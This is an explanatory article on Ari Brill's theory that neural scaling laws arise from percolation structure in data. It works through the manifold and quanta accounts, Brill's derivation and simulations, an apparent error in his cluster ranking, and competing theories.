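# Ari Brill's theory that neural scaling laws come from the structure of data

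## Who is Ari Brill, and what puzzle does his theory address?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers judge the network by its test error, or loss, which measures how far off its predictions are on examples it wasn't trained on. As networks or their training data grow, this error tends to fall along a smooth curve called a power law. This pattern is known as a neural scaling law, and researchers haven't agreed on an explanation for it. In December 2024, Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist who works on AI safety, proposed one in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which traces the laws to the structure of the data that networks learn from.

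In a power law, the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative power, and the size of that power is the scaling exponent. If the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the error to 10^(−0.1), or about 79 percent, of what it was. If the exponent is 0.5, the error falls to about 32 percent. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5 and roughly a thousand times as much with 0.1. Each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same proportion, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The law describes only the error above some floor, since nobody could predict every next word of a novel.

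It is not obvious why there should be a straight line. Error could have fallen quickly and then stopped, or dropped in a few large steps. But Brill notes that power laws, with exponents often around 0.1, appear across a wide variety of architectures, tasks and datasets. The exponents do vary. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) puts the exponent for growth in model size at about 0.076 for language and about 0.5 for image classification. In language, though, the line holds over at least five orders of magnitude in model size and hardly depends on the network's design. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence, improve at nearly the same rate, with losses that differ by a roughly constant factor. This suggests looking for the cause in the learning task rather than in the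 network's design.

### Cutting a surface into small pieces

Brill set out to unite two existing explanations of neural scaling laws. In one, the manifold account that Sharma and Kaplan developed at Johns Hopkins University, a network approximates a function piece by piece, and the scaling exponent depends on the dimension of the function's domain.

We can picture the function as a landscape over a unit square. A simple learner cuts the square into small cells and assigns one height to each. Halving the side of every cell takes four times as many cells in a square, eight times as many in a cube, and 2^D times as many in D dimensions. In general, filling a D-dimensional unit cube with cells of side s takes N = s^(−D) cells.

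Suppose the function's slope never exceeds some bound. Within a cell of side s, a constant guess is off by at most an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is at most proportional to s². Since s = N^(−1/D), the squared error falls as N^(−2/D). Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, can do better on smooth functions because they use sloping pieces instead of level ones. If the slope is well chosen, only the function's curvature contributes to the error. The error then shrinks as s² and the squared error as s⁴, or N^(−4/D). Brill writes both exponents as c/D, where c is 2 for level pieces and 4 for sloping ones.

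The arithmetic shows how expensive dimensions are, even for the better learner:

| Dimension D | Growth in pieces to halve a cell's side | Exponent 4/D | Growth in pieces to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 256 times | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 20 | about a million times | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 40 | about a trillion times | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers. If D were 3,072, the exponent would be near 0.001 and increasing scale would be almost useless. On this account, scale helps because real photographs lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, within the space of possible pixel settings. D is the intrinsic dimension of that surface. It depends on the task as well as the data, because a classifier can ignore variation that doesn't affect the label.

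The same geometry plausibly governs how error depends on the amount of data. If T examples are scattered over a D-dimensional surface, neighbours are about T^(−1/D) apart, and the error of a learner that interpolates between them scales with the same exponent. High dimension would also explain why the straight lines extend so far, because making the cells modestly finer requires increasing model size by many orders of magnitude.

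Sharma and Kaplan tested the relation in experiments where they could control the dimension. They generated target functions with random "teacher" networks that had 2 to 19 input features, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher. They measured the dimension D separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. Four divided by the scaling exponent came out close to D, as the theory requires. Results from small image classifiers also agreed quite well with the theory.

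The match was weaker for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the activations of a small GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, gave one above 90. This is consistent with the theory, in which 4/D is only a lower bound on the exponent because a function simpler than the generic case is easier to learn. Still, the language result is weak support, and Sharma and Kaplan would have preferred the exponent to equal 4/D. They also found that a single passage of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) yielded a dimension of only about 7, so one number may not be enough to describe the geometry of text.

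### Learning skills in order of use

The other explanation starts from the variety of things a network has to know. To predict text from the internet, it must recall facts, add numbers and follow a conversation between physicists. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that such knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be the ability to retrieve one fact or carry out one algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first. They call the list of quanta in that order the Q Sequence.

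To get a scaling law from this, Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), for some positive number α. If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, then for a network that has learned the first n quanta, the total loss from the quanta it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

If α = 1, for example, the quanta contribute in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The contributions left after the first ten add up to about 0.095, and those left after the first hundred add up to about 0.01. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore reduces the remaining avoidable loss to about a tenth of what it was.

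If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta, and the loss falls with parameter count at exponent α. The loss falls more slowly with data, assuming a network needs some minimum number of relevant examples to learn each quantum. When α = 1, the k-th quantum appears with frequency proportional to 1/k², so a network needs a hundred times as much data to learn ten times as many quanta. The exponent for data is therefore 1/2, and in general it is α/(α+1).

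Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task with 500 subtasks to test whether real networks behave this way. In each subtask, the network had to report whether the sum of three specific bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. A separate set of bits identified the subtask. The subtask frequencies followed a power law, with α set to 0.4. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The same mechanism might explain how large models can gain abilities suddenly even though their loss follows smooth scaling laws.

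Here the experimenters had built the structure into the data by hand. For natural language, they studied Pythia, a family of openly available models whose loss fell with size at an exponent of about 0.083. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues interpreted gradual improvement as several quanta contributing to one prediction. That interpretation makes gradual improvement consistent with their hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a skill that improved continuously could produce the same curve. They then used gradients (the parameter changes that would most reduce the loss on each prediction) to sort the models' predictions into candidate skills, and tentatively found usage frequencies that roughly matched the scaling exponent.

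The simplest quanta model also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size, since α/(α+1) is less than α, but in the studies that Sharma and Kaplan reviewed, the data exponent was almost always slightly larger. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a related discrepancy: the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. These findings are evidence against the simplest rule for how quickly networks learn discrete skills, but they don't rule out that such skills exist.

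### Why would data have this structure?

The two accounts depend on different properties of the data. Sharma and Kaplan derive the power law from geometry, given the dimension of the data, but they don't explain why text, photographs and board games should all have dimensions low enough for learning to work at all. It is also hard to see how a single smooth function could describe a system that writes computer code in one context and poetry in another.

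Michaud and colleagues allow for many separate skills, but they get the power law in the loss by assuming a power law in the skills' frequencies. They do not derive the value of α or explain how one quantum differs from another in terms of the inputs. The assumption may be natural for language because of Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency in a text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, but that law gives much less support for the assumption in images or games.

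Other theorists had also traced scaling laws to power laws in the data. Brill cites Marcus Hutter's 2021 model, in which features with power-law frequencies lead to power-law learning curves, and work on kernel regression, a classical statistical method, that starts from power laws in the data's spectrum. He objects that these models take the data's structure as given and "do not explain why this structure would emerge across disparate domains".

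Brill proposes treating the data as randomly connected and using percolation theory, the physics of randomly formed clusters, to work out the resulting structure. Many separate clusters correspond to quanta, and a single dominant cluster corresponds to the manifold.

### From gamma-ray astronomy to AI safety

Brill's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Advancing Blazar Science with Very-High-Energy Gamma-Ray Telescopes* (2021), was about blazars, galaxies whose central black holes power jets that point almost directly at Earth. He studied flares recorded by the VERITAS telescopes and applied deep neural networks to simulated telescope data. He then became a NASA postdoctoral fellow at Goddard Space Flight Center. In *Variability Signatures of a Burst Process in Flaring Gamma-ray Blazars* (2022), he derived the heavy-tailed distribution of blazars' brightness from a simple random process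 of bursts, a strategy somewhat like the one in his later work on data. For *Self-Supervised Learning for Modeling Gamma-ray Variability in Blazars* (2023), he trained a small Transformer to fill in masked points in records of blazars' brightness.

Brill signed the 2024 scaling paper as an independent researcher. It acknowledges a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the grant-maker EA Funds, and sponsorship from NASA. He later joined Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, as a research affiliate and now describes himself as a researcher there. The Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving supported his work on *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026).

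In July 2026 Principles of Intelligence introduced PIRAMID, a research division that applies statistical physics to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what computations a trained network performs. It named Brill to lead the team for data models and validation methods. The team builds artificial datasets with known structure, so that researchers can check whether an interpretability tool recovers that structure.

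Brill gives two kinds of reason for thinking that a theory of data matters for safety, one of which concerns forecasting and policy. If theory could show how close language models come to the best possible scaling, forecasters would have a firmer basis for estimating what larger models will achieve. In the 2024 paper, Brill cautiously suggests that understanding scaling laws better may help in crafting policy to keep advanced systems safe. He also points to a 2024 research agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues, which lists unifying the two kinds of theory among the open questions for language-model safety.

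The other reason, which has shaped more of his later research, concerns what networks represent internally. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) argues that being able to identify and audit the features a network uses would be a crucial step toward ensuring its safety. Interpretability researchers disagree about what a feature is. Brill suggests starting with the geometry of the data, because he expects a trained network's features to mirror it. In a forum discussion, he gave a reason to doubt that people could simply read off an AI system's concepts, which is that understanding an unfamiliar abstraction may first require learning many layers of lower-level ones. If networks do mirror their data as he expects, a theory of data could indicate in advance what to look for.

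## How does the theory get scaling laws from randomly structured data?

Brill's derivation starts from two assumptions about what a network has to learn, the first being that the right behaviour depends on context. A language model may have to finish a sonnet, complete a Python function or choose a chess move, and a rule that works for one of these is useless for the others. Brill therefore treats the task as a large collection of simpler functions, with a rule for which one applies to each input. Two neighbouring inputs are connected if the function that applies to either one would also give the right output for the other. Inputs linked by chains of these connections form a cluster, and a network that has learned the function from some members of a cluster can apply it to the rest. The network has to memorise any input with no connections, because it can't work out the right output from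 the input's neighbours.

The other assumption, which Brill calls general-purpose learning, is that the format of the inputs is unrelated to the structure of the world they describe. *Investigating Neural Scaling Laws Emerging from Deep Data Structure*, a write-up of a project that Brill mentored, gives the example of a dog, which could appear in a picture, a GIF, a paragraph or a poem without changing the facts about dogs. Brill reasons that if the format is arbitrary, the meaningful inputs should look randomly scattered within the space of possible inputs.

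Some data clearly break this assumption. If an expert chose a table's columns, the format already contains knowledge about the task. In modular arithmetic, the symbols directly reflect the operations. A network might also do well by exploiting surface statistics without modelling the world. Brill expects the theory to apply only to the extent that the data's structure comes from the world and the network learns that structure. Images look like a harder case, since shifting a photograph by one pixel rarely changes what it shows. Brill treats such regularities as part of low-level input processing and intends the model to describe higher-level content.

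### Turning inputs into a lattice

Suppose an input consists of d numbers, each with L possible values. The possible inputs then form a lattice of L^d sites, in which neighbouring sites differ by one step in one number. In Brill's model, each site has a probability p of being filled, independently of the others. A filled site is an input that belongs to the data, so p is the fraction of possible inputs that do. Brill suggests that a smaller p corresponds to a more context-dependent task, though he hasn't formalised the relation.

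Independent filling is a stronger condition than an arbitrary format, because inputs could be correlated for reasons unrelated to the format. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Tom Ingebretsen Carlson list random filling among the model's limitations.

The model is solvable because d is large. In a high-dimensional lattice a random path almost never meets itself, so the clusters have practically no loops and branch like trees. Each site has 2d neighbours. When a cluster is followed to a new site, 2d − 1 of that site's neighbours are unexplored, and on average p(2d − 1) of them are filled. If this number is below one, the branches die out and every cluster is finite. If it is above one, a branch can go on forever, and one cluster spans the lattice. The percolation threshold p_c is therefore 1/(2d − 1), or about 0.5 percent for inputs of 100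 numbers. The average filled site belongs to a cluster of about two sites when p is half of p_c, and to one of about a hundred when p is 99 percent of p_c.

Near the threshold, when d is at least six, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) for large s. Brill gets this exponent by calculating the average cluster size in two ways. Counting along the branches shows that the average grows as 1/(p_c − p) as p approaches p_c. If the number of clusters instead is assumed to follow s^(−τ) up to a cutoff proportional to 1/(p_c − p)², the average grows as 1/(p_c − p)^(2(3 − τ)). The two results agree only if 2(3 − τ) = 1, so τ is 5/2.

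The clusters also have an intrinsic dimension D of 4, regardless of how many numbers each input contains. In a cluster of s sites, the path between two typical sites has a length proportional to √s. The path wanders like a random walk, so the straight-line distance between its ends grows as the square root of its length, and the cluster's radius is proportional to s^(1/4). Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the number of sites by 2^4, or 16, compared with 2^100 for a solid 100-dimensional object.

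Above the threshold, the spanning cluster contains most of the filled sites. Its dimension increases with p until, far above p_c, it is an ordinary d-dimensional object.

### From clusters to two scaling laws

A network that learns the function on a cluster of size s reduces its error on s possible inputs, so Brill takes the reduction in loss to be proportional to s. He reaches the same result for next-word prediction by an approximation. A cluster of radius R is relevant to a number of prediction problems proportional to R^(D−1), and learning it improves each prediction by an amount roughly proportional to R. The total reduction in loss is then roughly proportional to R^D, which is proportional to s.

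Brill then ranks the clusters from largest to smallest and concludes that the k-th cluster's size is proportional to k^(−2). In the quanta account, the k-th piece of knowledge reduces the loss in proportion to k^(−(α+1)), so α would equal 1. The ranking step is doubtful, but the rest of the derivation works for any positive α.

A network with N units of capacity approximates each cluster's function piece by piece, as in the manifold account. Brill calls these units degrees of freedom, and their number need not equal the network's number of parameters. A cluster of rank k that receives n_k units has a remaining loss of k^(−(α+1)) × n_k^(−c/D). An ideal network would put each extra unit wherever it reduces the loss most, so at the optimum, one more unit would reduce the loss equally in every cluster the network has begun to learn. This requires n_k to be proportional to k^(−(α+1)/(1+c/D)).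 Beyond a certain rank, even a cluster's first unit would reduce the loss more elsewhere, so the network does not learn those clusters.

With α = 1, D = 4 and c = 2 (for a learner that uses level pieces), the capacity each cluster gets falls with its rank k as k^(−4/3). If N = 500, Brill's equation for the last cluster worth learning reduces to 3k(k^(1/3) − 1) = 500, so k is about 58. The largest cluster gets about 225 units, the second 89, the tenth 10 and the 58th 1. These figures use Brill's integrals in place of sums, which undercounts the capacity used by the largest clusters. Summing over individual clusters instead gives about 49 clusters, with 179 units for the largest.

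According to Brill's formula, about nine tenths of the remaining loss in this example comes from imprecision in clusters that the network has begun to learn, and a tenth from clusters it hasn't begun to learn. The precision term therefore sets the exponent, which is c/D, or 0.5. If c/D were much larger than α, a few units would be enough to learn a cluster well. Most of the remaining loss would then come from clusters the network hadn't begun to learn, and it would fall as N^(−α). In general, the exponent for model size is the smaller of α and c/D. The loss follows this power law only in the limit of large N, and it can approach that limit slowly. Raising N from 500 to 50,000 in the example reduces the loss about eightfold, while an exponent of exactly 0.5 would reduce it tenfold.

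For the data law, Brill assumes unlimited capacity and T training examples drawn at random. Training can adjust how a network's capacity is divided among the clusters, but not how the examples are. When α = 1, the tenth cluster receives a hundredth as many examples as the first, although the ideal network above would give it about a twentieth as much capacity. As in the quanta account, clusters missing from the training data contribute a loss proportional to T^(−α/(1+α)). Imprecision in the clusters that do appear contributes a loss proportional to T^(−c/D). The loss that declines more slowly eventually dominates, so the exponent of the data law is the smaller of α/(1+α) and c/D.

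With α = 1 and D = 4, two exponents are equal for the standard learners. For level pieces, c/D and α/(1+α) are both 1/2. For ReLU networks, where c is 4, c/D and α are both 1. When the exponents are equal, the loss has additional logarithmic factors and falls somewhat more slowly than the plain power law.

The theory idealises the learner by assuming that training is perfect, that every cluster's function is equally complex, and that working out which cluster an input belongs to takes negligible capacity. The last assumption could matter a good deal for a language model, which has to distinguish a great many contexts.

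### Where the earlier theories fit

The quanta and manifold accounts correspond to different limits of the model:

| Data and learner | Main source of remaining loss | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p at or below p_c, large c/D | Clusters not yet learned | α | α/(1+α) | Quanta |
| p at or below p_c, small c/D | Imprecision across many clusters | c/D | c/D | Manifold |
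| p above p_c | Imprecision on one dominant cluster | c/D | c/D | Manifold |

If c/D lies between α/(1+α) and α, the loss follows the manifold law as the model grows and the quanta law as the dataset grows.

Brill's main addition to the quanta account is to predict that α is 1, where Michaud and colleagues left its value open. He also replaces their all-or-nothing quanta with gradual learning, in which a network learns many quanta in parallel at very different levels of precision. For example, the largest cluster gets 225 units and the fifty-eighth gets one. However, the theory describes trained networks and makes no prediction about how training proceeds.

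Brill extends the manifold account by suggesting why the dimension might be low. Clusters near the threshold have four dimensions even when the inputs have thousands.

### Why would data sit near the threshold?

These results depend on p being close to p_c. Some physical systems drive themselves to a critical point, but p is a free parameter in this model. Brill argues that p is close to p_c because people select datasets from which something can be learned, and learning is both useful and efficient only near p_c. Far below p_c, the data resemble noise, so a network could memorise them but would learn almost nothing that carries over to new inputs. Far above p_c, one function depends on all d input dimensions and the scaling exponent is proportional to 1/d, so learning is impractically slow.

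This is a reasonable argument for ruling out the extremes, but the power law in cluster sizes requires much more precision. The formula in Brill's 2025 paper implies that if p is below p_c by a fraction ε, the power law breaks off at a cluster size of around 2/ε². If p is 10 percent below the threshold, clusters much larger than 200 sites are exponentially rare. If it is 1 percent below, the limit is about 20,000. In Brill's ranking, clusters whose ranks span five orders of magnitude span ten in size. For the power law to extend to clusters of ten billion sites, p would have to be within about one part in 70,000 of p_c. Selection for learnable data gives no obvious reason to expect such a close match.

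### A problem with the ranking

The prediction that α = 1 depends on how Brill converts cluster sizes into ranks, and this conversion appears to be mistaken. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it is. The number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), and summing this over all sizes from s upwards gives a rank k proportional to s^(−3/2). Size is therefore proportional to k^(−2/3).

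Brill's calculation uses the share of sites that lie in clusters of size s or more. A cluster of size s contains s sites, so he sums s × s^(−5/2), or s^(−3/2), which gives a total proportional to s^(−1/2). If k is proportional to this total, size is proportional to k^(−2), as he concludes. But the total measures how much of the data the large clusters hold, whereas a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large.

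For example, suppose a lattice has 1,000 clusters of at least 100 sites. Since the number of clusters with at least s sites falls as s^(−3/2), about 125 of them have at least 400 sites and about one has at least 10,000. The largest cluster is then roughly a hundred times the size of the thousandth largest. If the size of the kth largest cluster were instead proportional to k^(−2), the largest would be a million times the size of the thousandth.

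The difference matters because a size proportional to k^(−2/3) implies that α is −1/3, and the quanta law needs a positive α. If a million clusters followed the k^(−2/3) rule, the largest thousand would account for about 9 percent of the loss that a network could remove. If they followed k^(−2), the largest ten would account for about 94 percent. So on the corrected ranking, if a network learned clusters from largest to smallest, its remaining loss would not fall as a power of the number learned. The quanta half of the unification therefore does not follow from the random lattice, but the manifold law is unaffected because the exponent c/D for a single cluster doesn't depend on how the clusters are ranked.

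It would follow if a cluster's chance of being included in the data were proportional to its size. Picking filled sites at random and including only the clusters that contain them would have this effect. Among the included clusters, the number of size s or more would then fall as s^(−1/2), which makes size proportional to k^(−2) and α equal to 1. Brill's 2024 simulations included clusters in proportion to their size, since he grew each one outwards from a starting site. Natural data might conceivably do the same, but that would be a further assumption that doesn't follow from Brill's two.

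Brill's later work contains the correct count but doesn't apply it to α. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, he and Carlson point out that picking a random site favors clusters in proportion to their size, while picking a random cluster does not. They also calculate that the proportion of clusters larger than s falls as s^(−3/2), which agrees with the ranking by k^(−2/3). Their data generator starts a new cluster with probability 1/3 at each step, chosen to reproduce the 5/2 exponent. Brill's *Progress update*, a forum post about an earlier version of the generator, gives the same probability and doesn't discuss the ranking. His other forum posts and comments up to July 2026 contain no correction either.

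## How has the theory been tested and received?

Brill first tested the theory on artificial data built to fit it. In the 2024 paper, he simulated clusters on a Bethe lattice, an endlessly branching tree that approximates a lattice of many dimensions. He gave each site 200 neighbours to imitate inputs of 100 numbers, and filled sites at the threshold rate. He grew each cluster from a single site, discarded those with fewer than 300 sites or more than 30 million, and limited each dataset to 316 clusters.

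Brill also gave each site a target value for the learner to predict. He drew it from a bell curve centred on the value of the site's parent, the site it grew from. The values therefore drifted along the branches like a random walk, and neighbouring sites had similar values. He then rescaled the values so that every cluster had the same average and spread.

The learner used nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts that a point has the same value as the closest training example. Brill gave it a lot of help. He supplied each point's cluster and the full map of every cluster, so that the learner could measure distances along the branches. He also shrank predictions towards the average when the closest example was far away.

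On single clusters, the error fell with an exponent consistent with 1/2, as the theory predicts for c = 2 and D = 4. But some clusters needed many more examples than others to reach the same error, so Brill fitted a correction factor to each cluster and multiplied its allotment of training points by that factor. The factors ranged from 1 to about 20, were typically about 5, and were the only adjustable numbers in the predictions.

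Brill then tested the theory's prediction of how a learner should divide its capacity among clusters. He divided 500 units in 2,000 random ways, varying how steeply a cluster's share fell with its rank and the rank beyond which clusters received none. The lowest losses lay close to the predicted optimum. Finally, he computed scaling curves with 50 random seeds, and the median losses matched the predictions well, both as capacity grew and as data grew.

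### What the simulations leave open

The match shows that Brill's formulas for adding up the clusters work when the clusters have the sizes he assumed. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the set-up nearly guarantees the exponent of 1/2. The number of sites within n steps grows as n², so with T examples the distance to the closest example shrinks as T^(−1/2). The squared difference between two random-walk values is proportional to the number of steps between them, so the squared error shrinks at the same rate.

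The fitted factors also help more in one test than in the other. An ideal network could give extra capacity to a cluster that is hard to learn, but a natural dataset would not contain extra examples of it for that reason. With c = 2, imprecision within clusters sets the exponent for model size, so the simulations never reached the regime where unlearned clusters dominate the loss and the quanta law should appear. Brill lists training neural networks with larger c among the next steps.

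The simulations also cannot settle the ranking problem, because Brill's way of growing clusters favours large ones and so built the value α = 1 into the data. He chose 316 clusters per dataset so that one would be expected to exceed the upper limit of 30 million sites. A cluster grown this way that has at least 300 sites has a chance of about √(300/30,000,000), or 1 in 316, of reaching that limit. If he had picked clusters with equal chances, the probability would have been the cube of that, and he would have needed about 32 million clusters to expect one so large.

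### Neural networks on a single cluster

A harder test gives the learner only the input numbers. A participant in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried this under Brill's supervision. The participant placed one critical cluster in ordinary space, with each step along a branch going in a random direction. Storing tens of millions of points would have taken too much memory, so the participant generated smaller pieces and joined them, relying on the fact that a part of such a cluster resembles the whole.

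With nearest-neighbour regression, the slope of the error curve was −0.49, close to the −0.5 the theory predicts, and it did not depend on the number of input dimensions. This supports the claim that the slope depends on D = 4 rather than on the number of inputs, at least for this learner.

Neural networks with ReLU units should have reached a slope of −1. After an extensive search over training settings, two attempts gave slopes of about −0.7 and −0.5, and the second was no better than nearest neighbours. If 4/D were the right formula, these slopes would imply dimensions of about 6 and 8.

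The participant first suspected the dimension of the data. Several methods gave different estimates of it, and although some settled near four, the method Sharma and Kaplan had used did not. The participant then suspected the target function. Random "teacher" networks had produced rather featureless functions. Deeper, more nonlinear teachers gave the expected slope, but only over a twofold range of scale. Targets built from random waves gave it over a tenfold range but not beyond it, and were harder for the networks to learn.

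Featureless targets don't fit well as an explanation, because the theory predicts that the error falls faster for simple functions. Imperfect training is more plausible, since it could flatten the curve at large scale. The participant also went back to Sharma and Kaplan's original set-up and concluded that neural scaling results are hard to reproduce in general, so the problem may not be specific to Brill's clusters. Still, in the project's direct test of the theory on neural networks, the networks did not show the predicted exponent over any wide range.

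### Predictions about what networks represent

In 2025 Brill turned from error curves to the features inside a network, which he expects to mirror the geometry of the clusters. He sorted them into three categories:

- Context features identify the cluster an input belongs to, or a smaller group within that cluster.
- Component features locate the input within its group, so that the network can compute the right output.
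- Surface features capture regularities in the format of the data, or in logical operations such as modular arithmetic.

Some findings fit this scheme. Researchers have found neurons in language models that respond to French text, to code in the Go language or to patent documents, and these look like context features. Others have used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. When they enlarged the dictionary, a broad feature often split into several narrower ones. Brill expects this, because his clusters contain smaller clusters at every scale. But these findings came before his paper, and any account in which concepts form a hierarchy would fit them about as well.

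Brill also made riskier predictions. Sparse autoencoders should work mainly on data below the percolation threshold, where only a few of the many clusters are relevant to any one input. Component features should generally be four-dimensional, because the clusters are. Brill contrasts this with the multidimensional features that Engels and colleagues found in language models in 2024, which arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. These circles may be only weak evidence against his prediction, since he classes features for modular arithmetic as surface features and calendars are cyclic. However, a category for exceptions makes the prediction harder to refute unless researchers can say in advance which features belong in it.

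*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill's 2026 paper with Tom Ingebretsen Carlson, supplied data for testing such ideas. The data's target values have a built-in hierarchy. To create it, Brill and Carlson start with isolated points and add the connections between them one at a time, in random order. Whenever a connection joins two groups, the merged group receives a new hidden variable with a random value. A point's target is the sum of the hidden variables of every group it has belonged to, rescaled to keep its spread constant. By their formula, the target of a typical point in a cluster of 200,000 points depends on about 560 hidden variables. The point shares some of these with the whole cluster and others with only a few neighbours.

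They trained one network on a single cluster of 200,000 points and another on data from a set of 2 million points in many clusters. Each input had 100 numbers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the targets that each method accounted for:

| Method | Single cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

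For the second dataset, they dropped every cluster with fewer than 500 points. Their formula for cluster sizes implies that this left about 80 clusters, containing roughly a twentieth of the 2 million points. The dataset therefore lacked the long tail of small clusters that matters most to the quanta account.

Brill and Carlson tested whether the networks had learned the hidden variables by using linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a variable from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the variables more accurately from this activity than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for variables covering large parts of a cluster, perhaps because those can already be predicted from a point's position. Accuracy hardly changed from one layer to the next, so there was no sign that the networks built up the sum in stages.

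These results show that a network can represent such a hierarchy when experimenters build one into the data, but not whether natural data have one. The experiments also did not test for four-dimensional features. Brill and Carlson describe the probing as a proof of concept. A probe can show that information is present in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it, so they call for experiments that intervene on the activity. They add that their model cannot represent wholes made of parts and does not yet handle text or classification.

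The experiments did not test scaling, although the new data would suit such a test. With a new-cluster probability of 1/3, Brill and Carlson's generator reproduces the 5/2 law for cluster numbers, and the cluster sizes in the large dataset agreed with that law. The largest cluster should hold on the order of 1 percent of the 2 million points, whereas it would hold about 60 percent under the 2024 paper's ranking rule. Training networks of several sizes on the unfiltered data would therefore show what scaling law the standard percolation counts produce.

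### Other routes to a power law

Brill's argument starts from the idea that power laws in the loss come from structure in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used a very simple task to show that the loss can follow a power law even when the structure of the data does not. They drew a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking from node to node along randomly chosen links, and trained a small transformer to predict the next node. Nodes in such a graph have similar numbers of links, and the correlation between steps of the walk decays exponentially, so the data contain no power law for the network to learn.

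The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language. They trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on sequences that kept only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs, then on text generated by small transformers, and finally on ordinary web text:

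| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word-pair sequences | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

This result makes a straight-line loss curve weaker evidence of a hidden power law in the data, including the power law in cluster sizes. Neither earlier account easily explains the result. The nodes are about equally common, so learning them one by one would not give the quanta law, and Barkeshli and colleagues point out that sequences of separate symbols have no obvious data manifold. They suggest that power laws might arise inside the network during training, or that larger networks might be easier to optimise.

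The result counts less against Brill's theory than it may seem to, because data exponents near 1 are common in simple problems. Even a learner that only counts how often each link occurs has an excess loss proportional to 1/T. It is harder to explain why exponents for language are smaller, and the structure of the data did affect those. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that their random-graph results depended on careful searches over training settings, and that the fitted exponents changed with the range of scales included. On a larger graph with 50,000 nodes, the average exponent for model size was 2.4.

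Michaud and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia models, but their fit left out the floor below which the loss cannot fall. When Barkeshli and colleagues included the floor, they found an exponent nearly twice as large and a much better fit. The rough agreement between the original exponent and the estimated frequencies of skills is therefore weaker evidence for quanta than it seemed.

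*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct competitor, which derives the data-scaling exponent from measurements of text. Their theory starts from the weak correlation between distant words, which a model needs a lot of data to detect. In their measurements, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token that context beyond n tokens could still remove falls as n^(−γ).

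With T training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about T^(−1/2). Correlations between tokens n apart shrink as n^(−β), so a model can use context up to a distance of about T^(1/(2β)), where the correlations fall to the noise level. Avoidable loss falls as n^(−γ) with n tokens of usable context, so if the model quickly learns everything within that distance, the remaining avoidable loss falls as T^(−γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data would extend the usable context about 3.7 times and reduce the avoidable loss to about 65 percent of its earlier value. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141.

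Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on both collections and LLaMA-style ones on the stories, and the loss curves agreed with these predictions. They did not fit any parameters to the overall loss curves, but they needed trained models to estimate γ. The tests covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and the assumption that models learn quickly within that range may fail for other architectures or at the scale of commercial models.

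On this evidence, Cagnetta and colleagues' theory explains how loss falls with data better than Brill's does. It takes its inputs from a particular body of text and gives different exponents for different texts. Brill's theory gives an exponent of 1/2 for any data near the threshold, if α is 1 and c is at least 2, and there is no established way to measure p in a real dataset. Both theories could still be partly right. Cagnetta and colleagues describe how far back a model can look, while Brill describes how situations divide into kinds. Brill and Carlson treat hierarchies of parts and hierarchies of kinds as complementary.

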